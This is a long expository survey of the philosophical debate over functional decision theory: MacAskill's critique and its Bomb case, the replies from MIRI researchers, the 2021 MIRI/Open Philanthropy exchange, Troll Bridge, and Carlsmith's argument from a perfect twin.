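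In November 2022, D described a case that is awkward for CDT. Three identical autopilots send commands to a circuit that follows the majority, so that one fault can't crash the plane. Each autopilot can work out that the other two will almost certainly agree and outvote it if it differs. According to CDT, its own command then makes no difference, so it has no reason to steer one way rather than another. The obvious solution is for each to choose as if it controlled all three. D thought that FDT might do even worse than CDT, because an FDT autopilot would also suppose that past commands had been different, which would contradict its instrument readings.

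Schwarz replaced the autopilots with three human pilots who vote on whether to continue or divert. It seems obvious that they should vote to continue if all is well, and EDT recommends this. CDT seems to imply that each pilot should vote to divert, because her vote matters only if the other two disagree, and then something has probably gone wrong. He found this "perplexing" at first glance and remarked that it looked like a Newcomb-type problem that would be fairly easy to set up, although he had said in his original post that such situations practically never arise. He also wrote that he wasn't sure AI systems should be programmed to follow CDT, but suggested that the real fault might be building one system out of several separate decision-makers. He still thought FDT was crazy for judging acts by what would happen in a situation that the agent knows isn't real.

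Yudkowsky and Soares do not seem to have revised their paper in response to the report. The online version still says that Joyce's theorem applies to FDT and still includes the arguments about EDT and CDT that Schwarz called mistaken. Eleven months after Schwarz's post, MIRI announced in its *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) that the *Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal, had accepted another paper on FDT, *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

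## William MacAskill's LessWrong critique and the replies

Two months before that announcement, on 13 September 2019, William MacAskill posted *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* on LessWrong, where most of FDT's defenders would see it. Carl Shulman, one of his co-authors on *The Evidentialist's Wager*, had suggested the post as a quick way to understand the disagreement. MacAskill apologised that it was sloppier than a philosophy paper, said he was not much of a decision theorist, and explained that he meant the criticism as a sign of respect. He warned that he probably wouldn't have time to join the comments, and he doesn't seem to have defended his objections there.

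MIRI's Abram Demski commented at length on a draft of the post, and MacAskill answered two of the comments in the published version. Demski then posted his comments below it. MacAskill mainly criticized Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, though he had also read a revised version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case called Bomb, which reappears in *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, from July 2026. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and she will burn slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to see which box she would take, and put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, but left Left empty otherwise. The predictor makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion (10^24) cases. Her note says that she predicted Right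 and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and knows that nobody will ever predict her choices again.

CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes Left and burns, because she reasons that if her decision function returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, and there would be no bomb. MacAskill thought this much less plausible than anything CDT or EDT recommends.

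He used the case to show that FDT violates a principle he named Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain which situation she is in and what each option will give her, she should choose the option that gives her the most. Expected utility is a way of handling uncertainty, and this agent has none. MacAskill also addressed the possible objection that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact. He replied that people are certain of whatever they count as evidence, and that a similar principle about near-certainty would do just as well.

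Before the prediction, the average costs of the two policies look very different from the costs after it:

```
            Before the prediction         After reading the note
Right       $100                          $100
Left        10^-24 × cost of dying        cost of dying
```

Beforehand, Left has the lower average cost unless dying is worse than losing $10^26, roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output. The predictor could be much less accurate: if the agent considers death as bad as losing $10 million, Left is cheaper on average whenever the predictor errs less than once in 100,000 cases. Schwarz's Blackmail case has the same structure.

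One commenter complained that the case relies on people's trouble with tiny probabilities of terrible outcomes. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and had a one in 10^24 chance of burning them to death, but that refusal has nothing to do with FDT. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less reliable. With an error rate of 1%, Left would cost $10 on average and Right about $100. Taking Left seems less mad in this version. But an agent who has read the note loses $1,000 to avoid paying $100, so it still violates the principle.

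Others attacked the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs. Once the man in Parfit's hitchhiker has reached the city, he is certain that paying the driver will cost him $1,000 and gain him nothing, so under the principle he should not pay. An agent who always followed it could not make a credible promise, or a credible threat to strike back after a nuclear attack. Another commenter described a person who refuses to answer questions even when she is innocent, so that her silence will reveal nothing if she is ever guilty. In such cases, being known to follow the principle can leave a person worse off. MacAskill agreed, but he thought this affects what kind of person one should be without changing whether the act is rational.

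### Judging a policy by the probabilities that define the problem

Demski answered that one should judge a policy as updateless decision theory (UDT) does, by its expected utility under the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent has observed anything. By that standard, Left is the best policy in Bomb, and CDT and EDT fail. Demski compared the objection to the complaint of a gambler who loses a bet at excellent odds and then calls it irrational.

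A colleague at MIRI, whom others in the thread call Vaniver, made a similar comparison. Vaniver, who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* but was not speaking for MIRI, wrote that judging FDT by Bomb is like calling airline passengers morons because their plane crashed. Both comparisons leave out what makes Bomb disturbing, which is that the agent reads the note before choosing. Gamblers and passengers commit themselves before they know how things will turn out.

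Demski tried to close this gap with a rule about thought experiments. He said that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, which he called its construction, and that one should judge agents by how they fare under the whole construction. The description of Bomb includes the predictor's error rate, so it already covers the cases in which no bomb is present. If the description said only that Left is deadly and Right costs $100, an FDT agent would take Right. CDT treats the two descriptions as the same problem, but FDT treats them as very different problems.

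He also put the disagreement in terms of ordinary game theory. One can draw a decision problem as a tree, with branches for the agent's moves and for chance events. A strategy specifies what the agent does given any information she might have, and the best strategy has the highest average payoff over the whole tree. Game theorists often also require a strategy to be the best one from every later point onwards. CDT's advice in Bomb amounts to imposing that requirement, and UDT drops it. So one can defend choosing Left without using logical counterfactuals.

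MacAskill had seen a short statement of this standard before he published, and he answered it with a counterexample. Someone expected to prefer an avocado sandwich to a hummus one, but she has now tasted both and prefers hummus. By her old probabilities avocado has the higher expected utility, yet she should obviously eat the hummus. Demski replied that the standard ranks policies, which can depend on what the agent learns. Suppose she was 70% sure she would prefer avocado, and eating the sandwich she prefers is worth 1 and eating the other is worth 0. By her old probabilities, "always eat avocado" is worth 0.7 and "eat whichever I turn out to prefer" is worth 1, so by this standard she should eat the hummus. Usually the best policy is to act on what one has learned. Bomb is an exception because what the agent would do on reading the note affects whether she gets it.

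This answers the sandwich example well, but MacAskill pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares had not stated the standard in their paper. Demski explained that they had concentrated on harder cases, where uncertainty about mathematics makes the starting probabilities unclear. He also admitted that UDT is hard to apply to realistic situations, and that the game-tree version does not cover several players or uncertainty about logic. A person who found a bomb in a box would have no problem statement to take her starting probabilities from.

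Vaniver offered a case with lower stakes. A reliable predictor proposes a bet on a fair coin, staking $2 against the agent's $1. The agent can refuse to pay if she loses, but if she wins, the predictor pays only if it predicts that she would have paid after losing. Suppose she calls heads and the coin lands tails. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, she should keep her dollar. But people who pay when they lose make 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 per bet on average, while people who refuse make nothing.

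The case is close to counterfactual mugging, though here the agent loses a bet at favourable odds instead of facing a demand for $100. A causal theorist will say that it would have been worth a little money, before the toss, to bind oneself to pay, but that someone who didn't do so has no reason to pay now. Vaniver conceded that FDT's defenders need to justify weighing possibilities that did not come about, rather than only what follows from an act, and that their case for doing so had been less compelling than it should be.

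### What the simulation sees

Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, thought that one version of the Bomb argument works against it, at least as a theory for people. But MacAskill had not said what the simulated agent sees. If she sees no bomb, she takes Left, since it is free and harmless. A real agent who finds a bomb there must then be in the one case in 10^24 where the predictor makes a mistake, and what she does on seeing it has no bearing on what the simulated agent did. Under UDT she should therefore take Right, which is also MacAskill's answer.

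If the simulated agent also sees a bomb, the real agent can't tell whether she is the simulation. A selfish agent could therefore conclude that she should take Right. Left will kill her if she is real, and if she is simulated, her choice makes no difference to her because the simulation will end as soon as she chooses. An agent following UDT can't reason this way. UDT assigns values to whole histories of the world, and nothing in such a history marks one of the people in it as "me", so in effect UDT makes an agent care about her copies.

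Dai thought that people plausibly have selfish values of this sort, and that a decision theory for people should perhaps allow for them. He saw no reason to build an AI with such values, so he still considered UDT suitable for thinking about how an AI should decide. This makes Bomb a weaker objection to using UDT for AI than for people, though MacAskill had meant it as an objection to both.

Another commenter replied that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to take Left before she opened her eyes. Dai agreed, but noted that she could answer that she hadn't. He didn't know what to say to her unless someone could show that her values were mistaken. The commenter accepted this and suggested that she could adopt UDT at that point, with new values that count only the copies who had failed to commit and had seen the bomb. UDT would then recommend Right. Dai answered that she would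 no longer be selfish in the original sense. He added that she might want to think for a long time before changing her values this way, and that she probably couldn't make the change binding without some future technology.

Others thought that the predictor might not need a simulation. One commenter, who rejected most of MacAskill's criticisms, would take Left if the predictor had simulated how the agent would choose after reading the note, because the agent would then almost certainly be the simulation. Without a simulation, the commenter would take Right. They compared this case to waking up in the hitchhiker's place after the driver has decided to save him. Yudkowsky and Soares's agent, by contrast, pays the driver even when safely in the city.

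The story is also circular, because the predictor's note depends on her forecast, which may depend on what the agent would do after reading the note. The transparent version of Newcomb's problem avoids this because its rules specify which choice the predictor forecasts. Bomb needs a similar rule before FDT gives a definite answer.

### Predictors who go by nationality

MacAskill next objected that FDT takes two boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem. A predictor can forecast a choice without modelling how the person reasons. She might know that Scots tend to take one box and English people two, or how this person chose in the past. She might have painted the transparent box green, the person's favourite colour. The problem arises even if she is only slightly better than chance, so most possible predictors would work in ways like these. FDT would apparently treat their success as mere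 correlation and take both boxes. But the appeal of taking one box was supposed to be a reason to accept FDT, and MacAskill didn't think this appeal depended on whether the predictor had run a simulation.

Several commenters agreed that one should take both boxes when the predictor goes by nationality, and *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) takes the same view. Levinstein and Soares had already said the same about a predictor who goes by eye colour. If the predictor fills the box for every Scot and for no English person, an Englishman will find it empty whatever he does. One commenter added that EDT might also recommend taking both boxes, because the Englishman already knows his nationality and taking one box gives him no further evidence about the money.

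The example therefore separates the theories poorly. The objection is stronger if the predictor uses something the agent doesn't know about herself, such as the result of a test she took as a child. EDT would then often favour one box, and FDT needs a rule for telling whether the forecast depends on her decision function. Vaniver proposed asking whether the predictor relies on features that the agent controls by deciding. Simulation is the clearest example, and people will be able to simulate AIs. Vaniver admitted that the hard part is turning an English description into the right graph.

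Demski was more sympathetic to the objection. He agreed that FDT seems to take two boxes more often than it should, and said that some formal theories like FDT fail in problems where the agent can simulate the predictor. He saw such cases as tests that a future account of logical counterfactuals would have to pass. He also doubted that one should always take one box against a weak predictor. He proposed distinguishing problems where the act is only evidence about the money from problems where the money depends on the agent's function.

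He thought that even the nationality case could fall between the two. Suppose that 10% of Scots grew up with a certain fairy tale, and that this is part of why one of them takes two boxes. If she had decided otherwise, perhaps all of these readers would have too. If the predictor goes by the majority, another 10% taking one box wouldn't change the forecast when 30% of Scots already do, but it would when 45% do, and the box would then be filled. Nobody knows how to work out whose choices would change, so the example also shows how much FDT still leaves open.

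For this reason MacAskill called FDT "a promissory note" rather than a new decision theory. Demski replied, following Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory, that CDT too takes a causal graph as given and doesn't explain how an agent learns it. He conceded that such an explanation might seem easier to supply for CDT. But he wondered whether a robot that repeatedly played a game against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to conclude that it controls the copy than that the two are separate. Standard methods for discovering causes might then produce something like FDT's graph. He admitted that this would be an accident and not a principled basis for the theory.

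### Sudden jumps in advice

FDT treats a predictor very differently from a mere statistical pattern, but MacAskill argued that nothing in the world sharply separates the two. He imagined a physical process, S, that tends to make people take one box and also tends to put money in box B. FDT should treat S like the lesion in the smoking case and recommend taking both boxes. Suppose instead that S affects the money through another person, who examines S and fills box B if S will make the agent take only that box. MacAskill assumed that FDT would then recommend taking one box, and asked why adding an intermediary should matter. In a series of intermediaries who understand less and less of what they are doing, FDT's advice would have to change at some point.

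Vaniver denied that FDT would switch, because the intermediary only reads S, which stays the same whatever the agent's function returns. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* gives the same answer and adds that it doesn't matter how much the predictor resembles an agent. This answers MacAskill's first series, but he also described a second, in which S gradually becomes more complicated until it is a predictor. By the end of that series, S could include a working model of the agent, and FDT would then recommend taking one box.

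Commenters replied that sudden changes in advice are normal. A traveller choosing between two hotels, for example, switches at the single point where the price of one rises above that of the other. Demski observed that when an agent is unsure which of two causal structures she faces, a tiny change in the probabilities can also change CDT's advice.

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, for example, taking one box is worth $979,000 more than taking both if the forecast depends on the agent's function, and $1,000 less if it doesn't. An agent who gives probability q to dependence is indifferent when q × $979,000 = (1 − q) × $1,000, which makes q about 0.1%. Near that point, switching between the options barely changes her expected payoff. But for an agent who knew exactly where dependence began, a minute physical change in S would alter the advantage of one-boxing by $980,000.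 FDT's defenders could avoid this jump by letting dependence come in degrees, but they would have to say how to measure it.

### Two calculators

MacAskill's most general objection was that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical object runs. He changed the two-calculator example that Yudkowsky and Soares had used to explain subjunctive dependence. In his version, a foreign calculator is identical to an ordinary one except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't.

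If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If people in the other country put a minus sign before positive numbers and none before negative ones, the two machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thought nothing in the machines themselves settles the question. Likewise, whether a predictor's simulation of the agent runs her algorithm would depend on how its outputs are interpreted. She should take one box if it does and two if it doesn't.

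He expected that a theory of computation could make the problem worse. Most such theories say that an object runs an algorithm if one can match its physical states to the algorithm's steps, and there are usually many ways to do this. Some part of the US economy might match an agent's decision algorithm. If she supposed that her algorithm returned something else, she would then have to suppose that the economy changed too, even though the economy has nothing to do with the boxes.

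One commenter agreed that FDT is indeterminate, and that no fact settles which algorithm an object runs until someone interprets its inputs and outputs, but rejected the calculator example because the two calculators are isomorphic. Each calculator's outputs can be translated into the other's, so nobody has to decide whether their algorithms are the same. If the agent says "two boxes" and her simulation says "deux boîtes", she can compare that pair of outputs with "one box" and "une boîte", and choose the better pair. The relevant way to match the outputs is the one that bears on the problem. The agent and the simulation also differ in weight and power consumption, but this would matter only if the predictor's payments depended on it.

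*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* instead treats the calculators' algorithms as different but holds that both contain the same smaller one, which finds the correct answer before the foreign machine changes the sign. Unlike the commenter, it rejects MacAskill's conclusion, arguing that how people read a calculator's display doesn't change what the calculator does. Both replies suggest that in simple cases FDT may not need to settle whether two algorithms are the same, but neither addresses the economy.

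Demski agreed that this was a big challenge, and that a good theory of computation should not find the same algorithm almost everywhere. He thought he needed such a theory in any case. If minds are computations, whether an animal is suffering depends on what its brain computes, and people who hold this view can't say that computation is only a matter of interpretation. He also suggested that logical counterfactuals might be subjective, as many people think probabilities are. But he conceded that a further source of vagueness is a disadvantage.

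In a summary drafted for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a commenter wrote that the lack of a precise definition of similarity is a problem for anyone who wants to program FDT into a machine or state exactly which acts are right. The commenter still expected the intuitive idea of similarity to matter roughly as FDT suggests, so the theory could help people think about their choices even while incomplete.

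### Logical induction and the claim that physics is mathematics

MacAskill also asked what an FDT agent should imagine. He argued that if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336, either mathematics as a whole would be very different or every statement would be true. Because the laws of nature rely on mathematics, he pictured a world without atoms or electrons, where nothing had any value. Yudkowsky and Soares want the agent to picture the ordinary world with a different amount of money in a box. MacAskill mentioned a related complaint from *On Functional Decision Theory*, that the probabilities FDT needs are incoherent.

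Demski answered the complaint about probabilities with logical induction, a method MIRI researchers had published in 2016. It revises its probabilities for unproved statements as proofs arrive, and treats them like prices in a betting market. No trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking a limited amount. At any stage, the method can be uncertain about consequences of statements it already accepts, though it becomes consistent in the limit. This shows that probabilities can be useful without certainty about every logical truth.

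Logical induction doesn't supply the counterfactuals, however. Demski said that it had so far produced only a version of conditional probability for agents who are uncertain about logic. A theory based on this version resembles EDT and agrees with FDT in some problems but not all. To show that better results might be possible, he pointed to a form of UDT that uses provability logic. Its agent always makes one definite choice but can still compare several possible worlds, because what counts as possible depends on what the agent can prove.

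Demski called defining logical counterfactuals a grave difficulty. He would have considered it damning if some other theory could avoid it, but he thought none could. EDT runs into it when an agent can prove what it will do, as in the five-and-ten problem. He argued that CDT runs into it too because physics is mathematics, so imagining a physical event turning out differently means imagining a different mathematical fact.

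A commenter objected that one can describe a physical system by its state and a rule for how the state changes, then use the rule to work out what would follow if the state suddenly became something else. The imagined change breaks a physical law, which causes problems of its own, but the question is well defined. Demski agreed and withdrew his argument, saying that one needs more than "physics is math" to show that logical counterfactuals matter.

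The withdrawal weakens Demski's defence of FDT, because he had excused the difficulty by saying that every rival theory shares it. His point about EDT still stands. A defender could argue that even CDT may need a logical counterfactual in the case of a deterministic program, but Demski didn't argue this in the thread.

### Which theory gets the most utility

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that it gets more utility than its rivals. MacAskill collected passages from their paper and found that they meant several things by this. In some passages they compare how well agents following each theory do, and in others the average result of facing one problem many times. In others they write about results in practice, in fair problems, or in possible worlds other than the agent's own.

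To sort these out, he used the distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play worse than one who followed rules of thumb, such as not bringing out the queen too early. Similarly, a utilitarian can hold that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing and still advise people to keep their promises without calculating. Someone could always act rightly by this criterion without having heard of utilitarianism. Learning that the criterion is true could even make a person act worse by that standard, for example if others came to see her as someone who uses people.

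CDT and EDT are usually criteria of rightness for acts. MacAskill thought Yudkowsky and Soares mostly wrote as if they were looking for the best decision procedure, and then called an act right if it followed from that procedure. In that case FDT isn't competing with CDT and EDT, and comparing the three is odd.

MacAskill added that the best procedure depends on the world. Yudkowsky and Soares had written that everyone should be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill answered that if long-dead predictors had filled boxes for her and he didn't know the contents, he would hope that she followed EDT or FDT. If he knew what was in the boxes and she didn't, he would hope that she followed CDT, because she would get an extra $1,000. And if people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would prefer that she followed any other theory.

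In another of MacAskill's examples, his daughter might have a gene that causes cancer, and he would hope that she followed EDT. A commenter found this baffling, because once she is born she has the gene or she doesn't, and her decision theory can't change that. The commenter seems right that following EDT wouldn't help her, since it could at most be good news about her genes. The commenter also dismissed the burnings as unfair, and would want her to follow FDT even if the contents of the boxes were known.

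MacAskill also had a more practical objection. No human brain could do the calculations that any of the three theories requires, so he thought the best procedure for a person would be a collection of rough rules. He expected the answer to "what should we code into an AI?" to be similarly messy and to depend on the machine's computing power and surroundings. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* accepts that real agents can only approximate FDT, but argues that this is not an objection because they still need something to approximate.

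MacAskill complained that Yudkowsky and Soares claimed superiority for FDT on fair problems, a class they couldn't define. He also thought the claim begged the question, because causal theorists say two-boxing has the higher expected utility. Demski conceded that the FDT paper "dropped the ball" here. Yudkowsky and Soares could have used the game trees described above, in which one can't state an unfair problem because payoffs depend only on moves and chance. Demski suspected they had wanted something more general.

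Demski described FDT as an umbrella term for MIRI's decision theories and said some of its vagueness was deliberate. He mostly endorsed the claim that FDT does better only where it agrees with UDT. So the most precise defence in the thread is of UDT, and it leaves some of MacAskill's complaints about the FDT paper unanswered.

However, he didn't accept that the three theories have an equal claim to being optimal. If a CDT or EDT agent could choose a procedure for later problems, it would choose FDT over its own theory in many of the paper's examples, while an FDT agent would keep FDT. A causal theorist could reply that a CDT agent has this reason to switch only where switching can still influence the prediction.

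Another commenter thought the two groups were talking past each other because they treat formal theories differently. Philosophers ask what an agent with an urge to smoke should do, and discuss CDT as one idea with several formulations. People on LessWrong tend to regard each formulation as a separate theory. In their view, a program that has an urge to smoke and doesn't fully know its own mind isn't running FDT, so it makes no sense to ask what an FDT agent would do if it had the urge. The commenter agreed that people need a theory for agents who are unsure of their own dispositions.

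### Judging acts and characters separately

MacAskill liked LessWrong's interest in what sort of agent to be, which academic decision theorists seldom discuss. But he thought one could address this question without FDT. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* he proposed a "global" version of CDT, which applies the same test to anything one might evaluate. On this view, the right act, character, rule or motive is the one that causes the best expected results.

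In a prisoner's dilemma, a global causal theorist can say that defecting is the right act, assuming that the other player would use the money badly. She can also say that the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, if she will play many such games, if others can see what she is like, or if they offer opportunities only to people who have cooperated before. MacAskill would say similar things about blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker. He rejected the phrase "rational irrationality" because a rational disposition leads to the irrational act of cooperating, so no single thing is both rational and irrational.

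Demski was puzzled that MacAskill could accept this much and still see no clear sense in which FDT gets more utility. A global theory can evaluate an algorithm's output for a given input. In Bomb, the best output on reading the note is "Left", because changing the output also changes what the simulation does. Demski thought global CDT should agree, since on this description the algorithm's output causes the predictor's forecast. In his view, the best procedures follow the best policies, and the best policies choose the best acts, so an act the best policy recommends can't be wrong.

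A commenter suggested explaining FDT to philosophers in the same way, using only causes. Under CDT, someone building an agent that will later face Newcomb's problem should make it take one box, because this will cause the predictor to fill that box. On this account, an act is right under FDT if an agent built according to CDT would do it. The builder must decide using what is known when building the agent. The commenter thought philosophers could accept this more easily than logical counterfactuals, since they already judge a gamble by what the gambler knew when she placed it.

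This explains why MacAskill made Bomb so bleak. His reasons for having a cooperative character all depend on future effects, such as other people's trust. In Bomb the predictor is dead and the agent will never meet anyone again, so becoming a person who takes Left can't benefit her. A global theorist who evaluates the characters she could adopt now will favour one that takes Right, and will also favour the act of taking Right. Only someone who evaluates the algorithm as it was when the predictor simulated it, or who imagines building the agent beforehand, will favour Left. Demski and the commenter thought an agent should still act on that evaluation after reading the note. MacAskill thought that some of FDT's other problems might be fixable with a great deal of work, but that any version of it would violate Guaranteed Payoffs, so he saw little reason to try.

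## Conversations and forum debates since 2021

In the summer of 2021, Joe Carlsmith and Nick Beckstead, two philosophers at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had funded MIRI, questioned MIRI's researchers about functional decision theory (FDT) in a group chat. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant gave most of the answers. Rob Bensinger of MIRI posted the text that August as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021). Carlsmith and Beckstead could ask again when an answer confused them, whereas MacAskill had posted his critique of FDT two years earlier and left others to argue about it.

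### What the philosophers asked

Carlsmith began by asking for a case in which FDT and updateless EDT give different verdicts. An agent that follows updateless EDT picks the policy that would be the best news according to the probabilities it held before observing anything, then sticks to that policy. Beckstead suggested the smoking lesion. Demski answered that the comparison was lopsided, because FDT is a framework for MIRI-style theories, while updateless EDT is one specific theory. He had told MacAskill much the same in 2019. He also thinks that EDT and CDT give the same verdict in the smoking lesion.

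Garrabrant said it was easy to find cases where EDT and CDT disagree if both update on what they see, such as XOR Blackmail. To make the updateless versions disagree, he said, one has to "cheat" by giving the agent beliefs that break the rules of probability, since an ideal reasoner can always use the tickle defence. But he added that every real agent has such beliefs. In his view, EDT is correct for an ideal reasoner, and CDT is an uglier theory that agrees with it in ideal conditions and is better able to cope with other conditions.

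Carlsmith had been treating FDT as an updateless form of CDT. Garrabrant replied that there are three separate choices.

| Question | First answer | Second answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is the agent? | A physical object | An algorithm, which may run in several places |
| How should it compare options? | By what would follow from them (CDT) | By what they are evidence of (EDT) |
| What information should it use? | Everything it has learned (updateful) | Some earlier state of knowledge (updateless) |

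Garrabrant thought the FDT paper was mainly about the first question. He said most people at MIRI and LessWrong favour the updateless answer to the third question but still disagree about the second. Bensinger said that Yudkowsky and Soares had meant to stay neutral on the second question, but had explained FDT with causal graphs because they expected philosophers to find that easier. He admitted that the paper didn't make this clear. He also quoted Soares's recollection that Wei Dai had declined to be listed as a co-author partly because he disagreed with the emphasis on causal graphs.

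Carlsmith then tried to restate the first question as a choice between evaluating algorithms and evaluating acts. Demski corrected him, saying that there is no point in comparing algorithms because an agent can't change its whole algorithm, but that it does control its policy. He added that a person can see that she controls all her copies without seeing that she controls her policy. She would get Newcomb's problem right but be confused by the transparent version, in which the predictor responds to what she would do on seeing a full box.

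Carlsmith asked Demski whether an EDT agent that updates takes two boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Demski's answer, which departs from the textbooks, was that it depends on who knows more about the agent's choice. If the predictor knows more, the agent will learn from experience that its act carries information about the money, and will take one box. A CDT agent will eventually do the same, because no experiment could show it that the act doesn't affect the box. If the agent knows its own choice at least as well as the predictor does, it learns nothing new from the act and takes both boxes on either theory. Demski acknowledged that his assumptions about how a CDT agent learns are contentious. Most causal theorists would say that the agent already knows how the boxes work and has nothing to learn by experiment.

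Two questions stayed open. Demski called the choice of prior "a basic problem with UDT", since nobody knows how much an updateless agent should ignore, and he had at times thought that updatelessness was doomed. Beckstead asked how similar two people must be before one should treat the other's choice as her own. For example, he wanted to know how many extra votes a candidate gains when he votes for her. Demski would start with how strongly his decision correlates with other people's, and then ask how much the correlation changes if he forgets some of what he knows. He expected the answer to make little difference to voting, because very few people reason like someone whose vote depends on such arguments.

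A commenter proposed a small model with ten voters. Either all of them have a 60% chance of voting for the first candidate or all of them have a 40% chance, and the two cases are equally likely. Someone who votes for the first candidate should then assign a 60% probability to the 60% case, and expect 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the other nine to agree with her. If she votes the other way, she should expect only 48% of them to support the first candidate. A vote for the first candidate is therefore evidence of about 0.36 extra votes for that candidate among the other nine. EDT needs this quantity, but an FDT agent would need to know how many of the nine would have voted differently if her decision function had returned a different answer, and the model does not determine that.

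### Troll Bridge

Demski said that Troll Bridge is the case that really does separate EDT from theories like CDT, and that EDT fails there while versions of FDT often succeed. Nobody in the chat explained the case. An agent gets 10 if it crosses a bridge safely and 0 if it stays put. If the agent crosses and its axioms are inconsistent, meaning that they prove a contradiction, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. The agent searches for proofs of what each act yields and takes the act with the highest payoff it can prove. Its axioms are those of ordinary arithmetic, so crossing seems safe.

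Let C be the statement "If the agent crosses, it gets −10."

1. Suppose C has a proof and the agent crosses anyway. According to its code, it crosses only if it has also proved that crossing yields something better.
2. Its axioms then prove two different payoffs for crossing. They also prove that it crosses, because they can trace each step of its program. So they are inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
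3. So if C has a proof, C is true. The agent can prove this from its own code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove C. It stays where it is and gets 0.

As in the five-and-ten problem, a spurious proof stops the agent from taking the better option. "Playing chicken with the universe" doesn't help here, because an agent that crosses because it has proved that it won't must have inconsistent axioms, and the troll punishes agents that cross with inconsistent axioms.

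An EDT agent has a similar difficulty when it uses probabilities. If it already thinks crossing is a disaster, then learning that it has crossed would suggest that its reasoning is faulty, which is when the troll acts. A theory with counterfactuals can hold the consistency of arithmetic fixed, because crossing doesn't affect it, and then the bridge is safe. But FDT can't hold every mathematical fact fixed, since it lets a function's output vary in Newcomb's problem. To get both cases right, it needs a rule for which mathematical facts to vary, which the missing theory of logical counterfactuals would have to supply.

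### Carlsmith's argument from a perfect twin

Carlsmith had been working on an essay, *Can you control the past?*, and published it on 27 August 2021, two days after Bensinger posted the chat. In it he refers to the three choices in the table and to several of Demski's remarks, so in this case one can trace part of a philosopher's published argument to a conversation.

Carlsmith's main case is a twin prisoner's dilemma between two copies of a deterministic AI system, which are far apart and receive identical inputs. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. He asks the reader to imagine being one of the copies and wanting some words to appear on the other's whiteboard, which the reader can achieve by writing them on their own. No trick or sudden impulse can make the two boards differ, even for a reward of $10,000,000. So either both copies get $1,000,000 or both get $1,000,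 and he finds it crazy to choose the second.

He also objects to the numbers a CDT agent uses. Suppose the agent is 99% sure its copy will defect. It values cooperating at 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 and defecting at $11,000. But he argues that it shouldn't expect $10,000 if it cooperates, because the copy will cooperate too. A causal theorist can reply that these figures measure what each act adds to a situation the agent can't change, and aren't forecasts.

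Carlsmith accepts that this amounts to controlling the past. If somebody copied the system on Monday and it chooses on Friday, Monday's state and the program already determine the choice. The choice settles what that state was always going to produce, but it doesn't change anything that happened on Monday. He thinks this is no stranger than ordinary choice in a deterministic world, where the future is also fixed.

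His argument for one-boxing is less formal. He imagines practising Newcomb's problem with toy money for as long as he likes, trying feints, elaborate reasoning and hallucinogens. Box B is full every time he takes one box and empty every time he takes two. When real money appears, he expects to feel he knows what each choice will get him. He concedes that the argument is most persuasive when the predictor can anticipate any whim, and less so when the correlation holds only for people deciding in the usual way.

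He rejects the suggestion that CDT can get the same results from an agent's doubt about whether it is a simulation. He thinks two copies should cooperate if their choices are correlated closely enough, even if they want different things and each knows which copy it is because one has a blue hat and the other a red one.

Carlsmith is more confident that CDT is wrong than that any rival is right. He leans weakly towards EDT, but XOR Blackmail troubles him. If the predictor repeats the trick every day, an agent that pays will receive letters constantly, while one that refuses will receive them only when it has termites. He compares this with a predictor who writes to everyone once a year and puts termites in the houses of those he expects to refuse. An EDT agent pays and stays free of termites, while a CDT agent ignores the letter and gets them. Paying seems more sensible to him here, although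 in both versions the termites are already present or absent when the letter arrives. He suspects the problem in the original is that paying brings more letters, rather than that the agent is trying to control the past.

An updateless theory would handle both cases, but Carlsmith doesn't know which state of knowledge should set the policy. In counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, the agent has to know about the offer but not the digit, and perhaps nobody was ever in that state. Going back to childhood would restore beliefs he has since rejected. Going back further, to a soul that knows nothing about the world or even about logic, might commit him to building statues to "the average of all logically impossible Gods". He thinks much of the remaining dispute about cases like Parfit's hitchhiker is verbal, because everyone agrees that it is better to be the sort of person who pays.

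Soares sent Carlsmith comments and published them in 2022 as *Notes on Can you control the past*. He called the essay a great review of the theories and attributed its sense of magic to the mistake of taking "you" to mean one physical copy. In his view, a person whose algorithm runs in two rooms writes on the whiteboards in both, and nothing acts at a distance. This is the second answer to the first question in the table. It works for exact copies but is less helpful for Carlsmith's copies with different hats and aims, because they run at most similar algorithms.

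### Bentham's Bulldog and FDT's defenders

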